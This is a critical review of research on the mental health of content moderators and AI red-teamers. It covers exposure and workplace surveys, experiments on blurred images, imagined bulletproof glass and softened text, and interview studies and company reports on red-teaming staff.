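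Trained interviewers also assessed everyone, and licensed psychologists reviewed their ratings each week. The interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in one of the 19 moderators (5.3 per cent), whereas five had passed the cut-off on the questionnaire. Some moderators may have underreported their symptoms in the interview, as Gonzalez and Matias warn that people avoid diagnoses for fear of stigma and trouble at work. But the questionnaire probably overcounted, because four people in the comparison group also passed its cut-off and the interviewers diagnosed none of them.

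The interviews did find more illness among the moderators. Three had a current mood disorder, compared with nobody in the comparison group, and 11 of the 19 had previously had major depression, compared with seven of the 26. The paper's statement that moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder is based on those three people. The past depression may have begun before the job, so the difference could mean that moderation makes people depressed or that people with a history of depression are more likely to become moderators.

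Moderators also had much higher interviewer ratings for PTSD symptoms, but this is partly because of how the ratings were made. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one because of their work, but apparently only one person in the comparison group did, so the other 25 seem to have received a zero automatically. The moderators averaged about 5 on a scale that runs to 80.

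Three months later the gap in PTSD ratings remained, but the two groups no longer differed reliably in depression or mood disorders.

### Exposure or the workplace

The main disagreement is whether distress depends on how much disturbing material people see or on the conditions in which they see it. If distress rises with exposure (a dose-response link), that would suggest the material is the cause.

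Both Middlesex surveys linked more frequent exposure to distressing material with higher psychological distress. In the first, people who saw such material every day scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than once a month, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job. People who saw it weekly or monthly scored 2.12 points higher than the least exposed group, though that difference could have been due to chance. In the second survey, the daily group scored about 4.5 points higher than the weekly-or-monthly group and 4.7 points higher than people who saw distressing material more rarely. Because the two less exposed groups had similar scores, the risk may rise sharply with daily exposure rather than increase steadily.

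However, the link between exposure and distress in the first survey weakened when Spence and colleagues added three questions about work to the analysis: whether people talked to colleagues about distressing material, whether they felt bad about taking breaks, and whether they heard how their work helped users. The 3.35-point gap shrank to 1.07 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Frequency of exposure had explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in distress, and the three work questions explained a further 22.8 per cent. Spence and DeMarco reproduced the simple link but did not include these questions in their analysis of exposure, so they did not check whether the link would disappear again.

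The team concluded that supportive colleagues and feedback protect people from the effects of the material. That is plausible, but the analysis does not test whether exposure does less harm to people with supportive colleagues than to people without them. The same numbers would appear if companies with the worst material also treated their staff badly. As the team acknowledges, feeling bad about breaks may be a result of distress rather than a cause.

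Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between hours of exposure per day and PTSD or depression in either sample. Poorer workplace culture, which they measured by asking how much the employer prioritized wellness, was linked to more depression in both samples but not to more PTSD. Recent stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, were also linked to worse symptoms in most comparisons. The strongest predictor was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I am a failure."

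This last result is less informative than it looks, because thinking of oneself as a failure is a common symptom of depression, so the two scores are bound to rise together. Negative thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, but the analysis did not adjust for how depressed or traumatised people had been at the start, so those who were ill in the first round may simply have stayed ill. Workplace culture did not predict later symptoms. The paper's claim that its findings "strongly implicate organizational context" is therefore too strong, at least for a study with 45 people in its follow-up group.

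The two teams' results on exposure also conflict less than they first appear to. The Middlesex surveys compare people who see distressing material every day with people who rarely see it. The moderators in Gauthier's samples all did at least six hours of this work a week, and most spent four hours or less a day on distressing material, possibly because employers limited it. Going from rare to daily exposure could matter a lot even if going from two hours a day to four adds little. The Seattle analysis included the comparison group, who saw hardly any such material, but with about 40 people it could have detected only a large effect.

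The Middlesex measure depends on people's own judgment of how often they saw something distressing. The first survey defined this as something the average person might find upsetting, which helps a little. But a moderator who was already struggling might still report daily exposure, while another who worked through the same queue reported monthly exposure. In that case, distress would be causing the higher reported exposure. Company logs of what each person viewed would avoid this problem.

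An experiment could separate the effects of exposure to distressing material from those of working conditions. Suppose a company randomly assigned its 200 moderators to four groups of 50. The first carries on as before. The second spends half its usual time on distressing material and the rest on spam. The third keeps its usual material but gets guaranteed breaks and regular feedback, and the fourth gets both changes. The second and fourth groups should improve if exposure matters more, and the third and fourth if working conditions do. If good conditions protect people from the material, halving the exposure should help most where conditions are poor. The company would need to measure everyone before the change and keep following those who quit.

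An engineer at an AI company who red-teams one Friday a quarter resembles the moderators who rarely see distressing material, and the Middlesex results suggest keeping that exposure rare by sharing the work among staff. For a full-time rater who already sees such material daily, cutting an hour of exposure may help less than easing quotas or making it acceptable to take breaks.

### Whether workplace support helps

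Employers can change what moderators see, for instance by altering images, which Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They can also support the moderators themselves, usually through a wellbeing service with counsellors or coaches.

*Content moderator coping strategies* reports what the Middlesex team's first survey found about support. Two-thirds of moderators used a wellbeing service, but they were no less distressed than those who didn't. Moderators whose employer offered a service were less distressed than those without one, whether or not they used it. Similarly, moderators who felt able to talk to their managers were doing better, but actually talking to them made no reliable difference. Companies that offer counselling and have approachable managers may be better places to work in other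 ways, which could explain both results. Moderators who talked to colleagues were also clearly less distressed.

Counselling may help even though the scores showed no link with using the service, because people tend to seek help when they feel bad. If users start at 16 on the CORE-10 and counselling brings them down to 12, while everyone else stays at 12, a survey taken afterwards will show no difference between the groups. Measuring the same people before and after counselling would show the improvement, ideally with a similar group still waiting for help as a comparison.

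Some moderators also avoid these services or hold back when they use them. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which reviews earlier research, reports that moderators feared traumatising the counsellor or preferred to leave work at work. Contractors may not have access to these services. One moderator without adequate insurance had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to see a psychiatrist.

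Evidence is mixed on whether moderators who talk to people outside work are less distressed. The Middlesex survey found no link, but in Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms of depression and PTSD. This matters for AI staff because confidentiality agreements may prevent them from describing an unreleased model's output to a partner or friend.

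Spence and DeMarco's 2025 study concludes that dedicated services for moderators' mental health have limited effectiveness, though reports of the study make it sound more encouraging. Middlesex University's press release *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) announced that one such service had "made a real difference" to moderators' mental health. In the paper, people who used the service had lower secondary trauma scores, but their distress and wellbeing did not differ reliably from other people's. The evidence for the difference in trauma scores was also fairly weak, since a difference that large would turn up by chance about once in 28 tries, and the researchers had looked at three outcomes. Many moderators did value the service, with 60.6 per cent saying it made them feel heard or valued and 40.0 per cent thinking it had improved their mental health.

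The longest study followed moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who took part in the company's resilience programme. The sessions took place in paid time and taught skills such as calming the nervous system. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys from an 18-month period, though the average person's first and last surveys were only about 11 months apart. Secondary trauma scores barely changed, averaging 21.1, then 21.5, then 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or less counts as low. Burnout rose slightly, and resilience, which the programme was meant to build, fell slightly.

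The researchers took the stable trauma scores as a sign that the programme may protect people. All six worked for TaskUs, though not in the department that ran the programme, and the company's ethics board exempted the study from review. There was no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the sessions. The researchers argue that withholding support from people at known risk would be unethical. That is a fair reason not to leave a group without support, but TaskUs could have compared two programmes, as they suggest for future studies, or started the programme a few months later for some teams.

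Dropout is another problem. The first two surveys covered 311 people and the third only 131, and the researchers could not tell who had left the company, who had stopped answering and who had joined too late. At the second survey, the 131 people who went on to complete the third averaged 17.7 for burnout and 20.4 for secondary trauma. The published averages imply scores of about 19.4 and 22.3 for the other 180. The people missing from the third survey had therefore been doing somewhat worse, so their absence makes the final averages look better. The study also excludes anyone who quit in the first few months, because it covers only people who answered a second survey, at five months or later.

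TaskUs also screens applicants with a psychological test. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that scores on this test predicted moderators' later burnout and secondary trauma. If the company hires people who are likely to cope, its moderators should look healthier than those elsewhere even if the programme does nothing. This undermines the comparison with earlier studies of other moderators, which was used in place of a control group.

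### When the employer sends out the survey

Employers helped recruit several of these samples. In Spence and DeMarco's study, the company's trust and safety staff passed the link to their frontline moderators. Gauthier and colleagues recruited their international sample through emails to contractors connected with a major technology company. Microsoft funded that research but had no role in the design or analysis. TaskUs ran its survey itself. The pressures that make it hard to refuse a manager's request to red-team could therefore also affect who answers a moderation survey and what they admit.

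Fear would probably lead moderators to report better health than they have. A moderator who worries about losing the job has a reason to play down nightmares, and one who is badly affected may choose not to respond. Some might exaggerate in the hope of better conditions, but that would seem risky if they thought their employer could identify them.

The two Middlesex surveys are consistent with this pattern but do not prove it. In the survey distributed by open link, in most cases without an employer's involvement, 47.6 per cent of respondents scored 13 or more on the CORE-10, compared with 33.75 per cent in the survey distributed by the company. Pressure could explain the difference, but so could a greater willingness among unhappy people to answer an open survey, or the two groups' different ages, countries and material. Roughly 40 people at the company did not respond, so the true share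 there could be anywhere from 27 per cent, if none of them would have scored 13 or more, to 47 per cent, if all of them would have.

A promise of anonymity may not be enough to reassure people. Spence and DeMarco's survey was anonymous, but it recorded each respondent's age, sex, location and time in the job. Only two respondents worked in Europe and one in South America, so a colleague who saw the raw answers could probably have identified them. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company did, but respondents had to trust that no one would. Nearly a third of respondents had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the wellbeing service, and they reported much more distress than the others. If they also distrusted the survey, they may have understated their distress.

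Employers also influence which findings become public. The company in Spence and DeMarco's study does not want its data shared, so other researchers cannot check the analysis. Spence and DeMarco note that results like these could expose a company to legal claims, and moderators have sued over psychological injuries. Companies therefore have a reason to keep unfavourable surveys private, and the published studies may come disproportionately from employers that expected favourable results.

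Researchers could measure the effect of the employer's involvement by randomly assigning half of a company's moderators to receive the survey invitation from a manager and half from a university or union. Both groups would answer identical questions and send their answers straight to the researchers. If the second group reported more distress, the difference would show roughly how much moderators underreport distress when a manager invites them. An AI company could use the same method to find out how frankly its staff answer questions about a model's safety.

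### How far the findings apply to AI staff

These studies mostly leave out people who have quit. Gauthier's team and Spence and DeMarco surveyed current moderators, so they would have missed anyone who had resigned because of distress. This could make the job look safer than it is. It may also explain why the first Middlesex survey found no link between distress and time in the job, since people who stay five years may be those who can tolerate the work. Most of the data also come from assessing moderators only once, and no study assessed them before they started the job.

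The questionnaires may not suit AI testers well. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that checked the accuracy of such measures in related jobs, and identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers. Many were designed for nurses, therapists and social workers, and include questions about relationships with clients. The TaskUs study used one of these, with items about the satisfaction of helping people. A red-teamer who gets a model to describe an invented murder has no client and may not be helping anyone they can picture, so a low score could mean that the questions did not apply. The review also found that researchers had rarely checked the measures in the countries where much of this work takes place.

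Salaried AI staff differ from most moderators in ways that should protect them. Nearly four-fifths of Gauthier's international sample earned the equivalent of $30,000 a year or less, and moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision. An AI engineer usually earns far more, sees fewer items and can more easily find another job. The Seattle moderators are more like AI staff, because most earned at least $90,000 and eight of the 19 worked directly for a major technology company. Even so, three of the 19 had a current mood disorder, though the group is too small to show whether the work caused it.

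Gauthier and colleagues expect that red-teaming could carry similar risks if companies combine repeated exposure with pressure and poor support. The inference is reasonable, but they did not study red-teamers. None of these surveys measured the effects of inventing abusive requests as well as reading the replies.

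## Experiments on ways to reduce harm from disturbing material

Experiments can test a protective measure more directly than surveys can, by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. Most experiments so far have used volunteers who act as moderators for an hour or less.

### How a simulation works

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia have developed a simulation and used it in several studies. They recruit crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read rules based on Facebook's and take a short quiz on them. They then look at 32 images and decide whether each one breaks a rule and, if so, which one. Most of the images are disturbing, such as pictures of dead bodies, torture or cruelty to animals. A few are harmless, which lets the researchers check that participants are paying attention.

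The volunteers rate their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read an unrelated article for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images involuntarily comes to mind. Psychologists call these memories intrusions. Persistent intrusions are a characteristic symptom of PTSD, but having some a few minutes after seeing an image of a corpse is not a sign of illness. Asking people to watch for intrusions may also cause some.

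Judging disturbing material does not seem to make it more upsetting. *The role of decision making* (2026) describes three experiments. In one, volunteers who judged the content had fewer intrusions than a comparison group, and in another the two groups did not differ. In the third, people who only looked at the images ended up in a worse mood than people who judged them. Having software judge the material would therefore probably not protect a company's raters if they still looked at all of it.

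### Imaginary bulletproof glass

Guides for journalists who handle graphic footage sometimes advise them to picture a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first test of this advice. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to do a simulation with or without this technique, and analysed results from 100 people who used it and 102 who did not.

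The first group read an instruction to imagine "a very thick pane of bulletproof glass" in front of each image. They had to answer a question about the instruction correctly and describe how the glass would look at their own desk. They also got three reminders during the task. Both groups felt much worse afterwards, by almost the same amount:

| Average score | No glass, before and after | Imagined glass, before and after |
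|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (6–24) | 9.1, then 14.3 | 9.4, then 14.2 |
| Negative mood (10–50) | 12.1, then 17.5 | 12.6, then 17.7 |
| Positive mood (10–50) | 30.1, then 24.6 | 30.5, then 24.1 |
| Intrusions in five minutes | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A study may find no difference simply because it was too small. McDonough and colleagues therefore also compared how likely their results would be if the glass did nothing with how likely they would be if it did something. For the four measures in the table, the results were three to six times more likely if it did nothing. The study could still have missed a small benefit, because the team chose a sample size meant to detect a small-to-medium one.

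The ratings of intrusions were a partial exception. Volunteers who had intrusions rated them on eight unpleasant qualities, and those who had imagined the glass rated theirs as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 out of 7), less unwanted and less intrusive. The other five ratings, including distress, differed in the same direction, but chance could explain those differences. With eight comparisons, one or two may look convincing by luck, although the results for vividness and unwantedness would remain significant after the usual correction for this. People who had just practised a protective technique may also have been inclined to say it helped. The title *No evidence of protection* is therefore slightly too strong, but the advice not to recommend the technique seems right, because it could give people false confidence.

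Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass said it had helped them. Their anxiety rose by 6.2 points on average, compared with 3.7 points among the other 60. McDonough and colleagues suggest that the people most upset by the images had the strongest motive to believe the glass helped. The 40 had also started out calmer, so their anxiety had more room to rise. Either way, a wellbeing team that asked staff whether the technique worked would have been misled.

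### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey, and researchers have tested both. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied moderators at Google during their normal work. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then grey images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Positive mood improved with grey images and got worse with blurred ones, which moderators found irritating. Neither change affected negative mood.

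Everyone saw the unaltered images first and no group kept seeing them, so an easier fortnight at work could have produced the same improvement. The moderators also knew that the images had changed and could probably guess why. Later papers disagree about what the Google study found on accuracy. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites it as evidence that blurring makes moderators less accurate, whereas *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as finding no loss of performance.

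Das and colleagues tested whether letting workers control the blur would help. They gave each crowdworker nine images, a mix of sexual, violent and safe ones, in one of six formats. One group saw the originals, and two saw a fixed blur, either medium or strong. The other three groups started with a strong blur that they could reduce, one with a slider, one by clicking on part of the image and one by hovering the mouse over it. The strong fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points and the medium one by about 12. The hover group was as accurate as the group that saw the originals, and no slower.

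The results for mood were less clear. In the hover group, 21 per cent agreed that they would feel burned out by this work, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw the originals. Overall exhaustion was also reliably lower with hovering, and positive mood was higher with the slider. But negative mood was much the same in every group, and the clicking version seemed to leave people more exhausted than no blur at all, perhaps because it took so many clicks. The published percentages imply only 30 to 40 people per format, and participants had seen only nine images when they guessed how the job would feel.

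The Flinders group then ran two larger experiments, which Lewitzka and colleagues published in 2026. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 volunteers to view original, grey or blurred images. The three groups did not differ reliably in mood, anxiety or the number and quality of their intrusions. Volunteers who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, so they may have pictured much of what the blur hid. This explanation is tentative because the team did not ask people who saw the originals a comparable question.

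In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and half of those gave accuracy as a reason. People who chose grey or blurred images felt no better afterwards than the rest, and they found their intrusions more distressing. The altered images may not have caused that distress, since squeamish people were probably more likely to choose them. Yet 68 per cent of those who chose grey said it made the images less upsetting.

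Accuracy barely varied between groups, with volunteers catching an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules. This is compatible with the large losses that Das and colleagues found, because Lewitzka's team used a milder blur and adjusted or replaced any image that people could not recognise through it. They also excluded volunteers who got more than three of the 14 wrong, which would have hidden some of any loss in accuracy.

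These experiments give a company little reason to rely on fixed blurring. Letting people uncover an image bit by bit is more promising and did not reduce accuracy, but nobody in these studies tried it for more than a few minutes. The measured benefit of grey images comes from the one study without a comparison group.

### Pleasant pictures and content warnings

An employer can also change the breaks instead of the material. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had 387 people, nearly all with moderation experience, read hundreds of invented social media posts, many of them racist or threatening, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, one group saw only the words "Take a break!", while the others also saw baby animals or beautiful landscapes.

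Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw either kind of picture were more tired and distressed at the end than those who saw only the words. The pictures made no reliable difference to less experienced people. McDonough and colleagues report that the pictures increased stress too, but stress did not differ reliably between the groups. Cook and colleagues did not report whether the pictures affected accuracy.

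They suggest that kittens reminded experienced moderators of the innocent people they were trying to protect. The groups may also have differed from the start. A mistake in the survey let volunteers pick one of three links instead of being assigned to a group at random, some could have taken part twice, and nobody measured their mood beforehand. By contrast, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* found that showing moderators pleasant clips between disturbing videos reduced negative emotions, as did turning the footage into a cartoon. An employer should not expect pleasant pictures to help much, but the evidence that they cause harm is weak.

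Content warnings have also had disappointing results. In 2023, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister found that Instagram's sensitive-content screens made people anxious while they waited to see the picture and did not soften their reaction to it. McDonough and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who expected a warning to help them reported worse outcomes, much like the volunteers who believed in the glass.

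Warnings can still be worthwhile if the company lets people switch tasks, because a red-teamer who learns on Thursday that Friday's session is about child abuse can then ask for different work. If they can't switch, the warning may only make them worry overnight.

### Why text is harder to soften

Much of an image's emotional force comes from colour and detail, which a moderator can often do without. A stabbing is still obvious in a greyscale photograph. But the harm in text comes mostly from its meaning, which is also what the moderator has to judge.

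Park and colleagues tested HateBuffer, their tool for softening text. It hides the name of the group that a comment attacks and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. Moderators can click to see the original words. The team recruited 80 Korean speakers and divided them into four groups of 20. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw the milder phrases, and one had the full tool. Everyone judged 100 comments, half of them hateful.

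The groups did not differ in mood or fatigue, though with 20 people in each, the study could have detected only a large effect. In interviews, many users praised the tool for giving them time to prepare. Accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent in every group, and people who saw the milder phrases caught slightly more of the hateful comments.

That is encouraging for moderators who only decide whether to delete a comment, but less so for AI raters, because people who saw altered comments also rated the hate in them as less severe. Suppose a rater scores a model's insults from 1 to 5, and software softens each one first to protect the rater. An insult that deserves a 5 might get a 3, which would make the model look safer than it is, and the company would then train the next model on that score.

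Someone also has to find the offensive words before software can replace them. In this experiment, people had already marked the offensive phrases in the dataset the comments came from. GPT-4o suggested milder versions, and the researchers picked the best. A company that could reliably identify every harmful phrase in a new model's output would need raters less.

These tools suit red-teaming even less, because the worker writes the abusive prompt. An engineer who is trying to get a model to encourage self-harm has to imagine a vulnerable person, work out what would push them further and type it. A filter can't shield the engineer from material they thought up themselves. Software could soften the model's reply, but the engineer usually needs its exact wording to plan the next attack. Red-teamers also describe guilt about what they have written, which blurring doesn't relieve.

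Some simple measures would also apply to red-teamers, who can take breaks, share the worst subjects among more people and reuse old attacks. Software can generate variations on a prompt that a person has written. None of the experiments described here tested these measures on people who write abusive prompts.

### Hurting a character who is not real

An experiment in virtual reality suggests that knowing the other party is software does not completely protect red-teamers. That nobody gets hurt is still one reason to expect red-teaming to be easier than moderation, where the worker may be looking at a real victim.

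In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that, and many continued to the end. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated the procedure with a computer-generated woman, who protested and eventually demanded to stop. All 34 volunteers knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Those who could see and hear her still tended to react as if both were real, in their reported feelings, behavior and physical signs of stress.

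The other volunteers met her briefly before a curtain came down, and then communicated with her only by text. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, a review, reports that six of the 23 volunteers who could see and hear her stopped early, while none of the 11 who used text did. The difference is suggestive but could be due to chance. If the same six people would have stopped in either group, all six would end up in the larger group about one time in 13.

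Most red-teaming happens in text, like the condition in which everybody carried on. Text may cause less stress, or it may just make the stress easier to ignore. The virtual woman could also say very little, whereas a current chatbot can produce long pleas in its own voice. Testing a companion app by abusing its character until it breaks down would be fairly close to Slater's set-up. Getting a model to write bomb-making instructions would differ because no character suffers, and any distress would come from thinking about how someone might use the answer.

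The experiment measured stress during a single session, not lasting harm, but it shows that "it's only a computer" is a poor reason for a manager to dismiss a tester's discomfort.

### What volunteers cannot show

Volunteers in these experiments could leave whenever they liked, and Cook and colleagues reminded theirs within the task that they could click away. This freedom is ethically necessary, but it means that the people most upset by the material may be missing from the results, as in the surveys of working moderators. An employee who is just as upset may stay at work for the rest of the day.

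The experiments also used very little material. Lewitzka and colleagues estimate that a moderator reviews roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day. At that rate, the 32 images in their simulation would take between 8 and 22 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A technique could conceivably start to help only after months of practice, or it could work at first and then wear off. Only the Google study followed people for weeks, and none of these experiments tracked intrusions for longer than a few minutes.

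The volunteers also had no manager. The nearest equivalent was their approval record on Mechanical Turk, since Das and colleagues accepted only workers who had had more than 98 per cent of their past tasks approved. A bad rating could lose someone future work, but it would not come from a person who decides their promotion.

A protective tool helps only people who feel free to use it. Even with no boss watching, half of those who chose unaltered images did so partly to be accurate. A rater whose manager counts mistakes would have more reason to leave the blur off, and a red-teamer whose manager counts successful attacks would have more reason to skip a break. A company could test this by giving all its raters the same adjustable blur, then telling a randomly chosen half that their managers would see how often they used it. Any drop in use among that half would show how much supervision discourages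 people from protecting themselves. But an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers threaten anyone's job, so evidence about people who feel unable to refuse has to come from real workplaces.

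## Interviews and company reports on AI red-teamers

A few researchers have studied red-teamers in real workplaces. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22, both conducted in the summer of 2023, followed by workshops with 14. The participants did what the researchers call responsible AI content work, which covers moderating posts, labelling data and red-teaming. Only nine of the survey respondents did any red-teaming, and five of those also did other content work. Seven of the 22 interviewees were red-teamers.

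About 78 per cent of the survey respondents were full-time employees, and nearly all the others were full-time contractors. However, the team recruited through outsourcing firms as well as technology companies. To protect respondents, it did not ask who employed them. Some of the "employees" may therefore work for a vendor, which would make them contractors from the AI company's point of view.

### What the red-teamers described

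One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then worked through the material with the team. From accounts like this, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce something harmful. They call this moral injury, which means lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to stop, something one believes is wrong. Another red-teamer liked working from a ready-made list of attacks because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

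If the testers who are best at attacking models feel the worst, a company that loses its most troubled testers may also get worse data.

The evidence for moral injury is thin. The researchers do not say how many red-teamers felt this way, and the symptoms they asked respondents to rate were poor sleep and intrusive memories, not guilt. In the workshops, moral injury was among the three problems, out of eleven, that participants were least inclined to endorse. That is only weak evidence against it, because most participants were moderators, designers or annotators. Only one, a volunteer, described themselves as an AI tester.

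The survey's symptom figures combine everyone's answers, so they mostly describe moderators and labellers. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good" (3.46 out of 5), and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 on a seven-point scale). People who worked with content for longer without a break slept worse (a correlation of 0.43, or about 18 per cent of the variation in sleep quality), though long hours of any work might also worsen sleep.

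Red-teamers had shorter hours, with a median of 15 a week and an hour and a half at a stretch, compared with three and a half hours for the whole sample. If exposure matters, they had an easier time in 2023 than the moderators did, but they did not expect this to last. One said the team's review sessions were "always overbooked", and another was nervous about keeping up with the volume to come.

All 67 respondents said they could get professional support such as therapy, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. The slightly lower share among red-teamers could easily be chance. One red-teamer didn't feel affected enough to go. Another said that the wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", so for some people the employment contract determined whether they could attend. A third red-teamer said a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after an occasional red-teaming session,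 but would make Tetris compulsory for anyone who did the work for six and a half hours a day.

The study examined how people cope with the work, but not whether they could have refused it. Several participants wanted clearer warnings about the content before they started, and one suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other assignments. A workshop participant called their own team's job advertisement "absurdly vague", which weakens the case that accepting such a job amounts to consent.

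Some staff may also find it harder than others to refuse this work. One red-teamer wanted a varied team, because "a team full of white guys" would miss things, but added that repeatedly reading insults about one's own group can have a long-term effect. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies rely unfairly on their minority employees. If a company has three Muslim engineers and wants to test a model for anti-Muslim abuse, those three are the obvious people to ask. They would improve the results but bear most of the distress, and each would know that refusing would leave the work to the other two.

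*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events to examine how people are adapting red-teaming to generative AI. Such events reveal little about whether employees can refuse to test models, because a volunteer can usually leave without upsetting an employer.

### Red-teaming as "interactional labor"

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Sachin Pendse and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, base their theory of red-teaming on how it differs from content moderation. Moderators judge what other people have made, but red-teamers help create the harmful text themselves. To test for racist output, for example, a red-teamer plays a racist, coaxes the model into joining in, records how it was done and then starts again. The paper calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it carries mental health risks of its own.

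Their evidence comes partly from studies of people who have caused real harm. American veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers adjust for how much violence they saw. Slaughterhouse workers also report intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression. Red-teamers do not kill anyone, so the argument also relies on Slater's virtual-reality experiment, in which people showed stress while hurting a character they knew was not real.

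Pendse and colleagues then compare each stage of red-teaming to an established profession and borrow its protective habits. They compare playing the attacker to acting. Some performers who played patients for medical trainees developed symptoms like those they acted out. Drama teachers therefore recommend "de-roling", in which performers do something to remind themselves who they are apart from the character, and debriefing, in which they discuss how the part felt. A red-teamer could use a separate username and chat application for attacks, and the team could meet afterwards to discuss both which attacks worked and how it felt to succeed.

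Red-teamers also have to imagine the people a model might hurt, and there is always another harm to think of. Therapists face something similar and can develop compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by the job. Social workers are advised to vary their caseloads, and a red-team manager could likewise rotate people between projects. Therapists also draw strength from seeing their work as part of a larger cause. The paper suggests that red-teamers regard their skill as playfulness or creativity, not a sign of bad character.

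Red-teamers' work documenting harm is compared to that of conflict photographers, some of whom treat disturbing images like radiation and monitor their own exposure. One method is to write down in advance how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, outlook and body. A photographer who knows that missed deadlines and nausea are warning signs can cut back when they appear. Some newsrooms also appoint a staff member to watch for distress among colleagues and direct them to support.

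Content moderators are the model for coping with repeated exposure to harmful material. They view images at a smaller size, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues. Pendse and colleagues propose paying current and former red-teamers to support their peers, keeping counsellors separate from the employer, and telling testers which safety features their attacks led to.

This is an argument by analogy. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red-teamers, and none of the four comparisons shows how often red-teaming harms people or whether a habit borrowed from another job would help. Acting is a fairly close analogy, since both jobs involve speaking as someone repellent for an audience that knows it is a performance. Killing in war is a much weaker one, because nobody dies in a red-teaming session.

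One of the borrowed habits, imagining bulletproof glass, did not improve people's mood when McDonough and colleagues tested it. Others depend on the tester being candid. An engineer who notices the warning signs still has to tell someone, possibly the person who writes the engineer's appraisal. The paper's suggestion that red-teamers from different companies debrief together would avoid this problem. The suggestion assumes that non-disclosure agreements cover the faults testers find but not their feelings about them, which a cautious employee would want to check with a lawyer first.

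The paper also overstates the existing evidence. It says that 93.1 per cent of moderators in the first Middlesex survey had moderate to severe distress, but the survey found 34.6 per cent. It also says that red-teamers report nightmares, poor sleep and hypervigilance, citing a newspaper essay and *AURA*, where most of the people describing symptoms did not red-team. Gillespie and colleagues also rely on *AURA* for moral injury. All three papers, which Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote, discuss moral injury in red-teamers on the basis of the same seven interviews.

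In a first-hand essay in the *Boston Globe* in 2024, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong wrote that red-teaming "takes a deep emotional toll", and described an image of a severed head that they expected to remember for far too long. Their account shows that the work can stay with people who do it, but not how common that is, and neither was writing as an AI company's employee.

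### Anthropic's happier testers

An early Anthropic study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to say something harmful. The paper reports that these workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

The paper's only mood scores, however, come from people who reviewed the attacks after they were over. These reviewers, freelancers from the platform Upwork, read a sample of the conversations, rated how well each attack had worked and labelled its subject. Fifteen of them filled in an optional survey, some more than once, giving 49 responses. They rated how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Pendse and colleagues describe the results as coming from red-teamers,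 but the survey was about reading attacks, not making them, so it can't test the theory that red-teamers' distress comes from creating the harm themselves.

The reviewers' average ratings for the five unpleasant feelings were low, from 0.16 for "hostile" to 0.31 for "upset". Their averages for the five pleasant feelings were higher, from 0.92 for "inspired" to 1.73 for "attentive", but still below the middle of the scale. Some reviewers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun".

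Averages this low can hide one person's distress. "Ashamed" averaged 0.24 across 49 responses, which would result if twelve responses were 1 and the rest 0, or if one reviewer answered three times with the maximum score and every other response was 0. The researchers sent the survey by hand through a shared chat channel, and responses were sporadic. Someone who had started to dread the work could have stopped answering, or stopped reviewing.

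Several features of the project probably made it easier than a job on a red team. Ganguli and colleagues consulted online safety professionals and warned people clearly about the content. Attackers chose their own subjects and could avoid any that upset them. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour rather than by the item, so skipping did not reduce their pay. They could also talk to each other and to the researchers every day.

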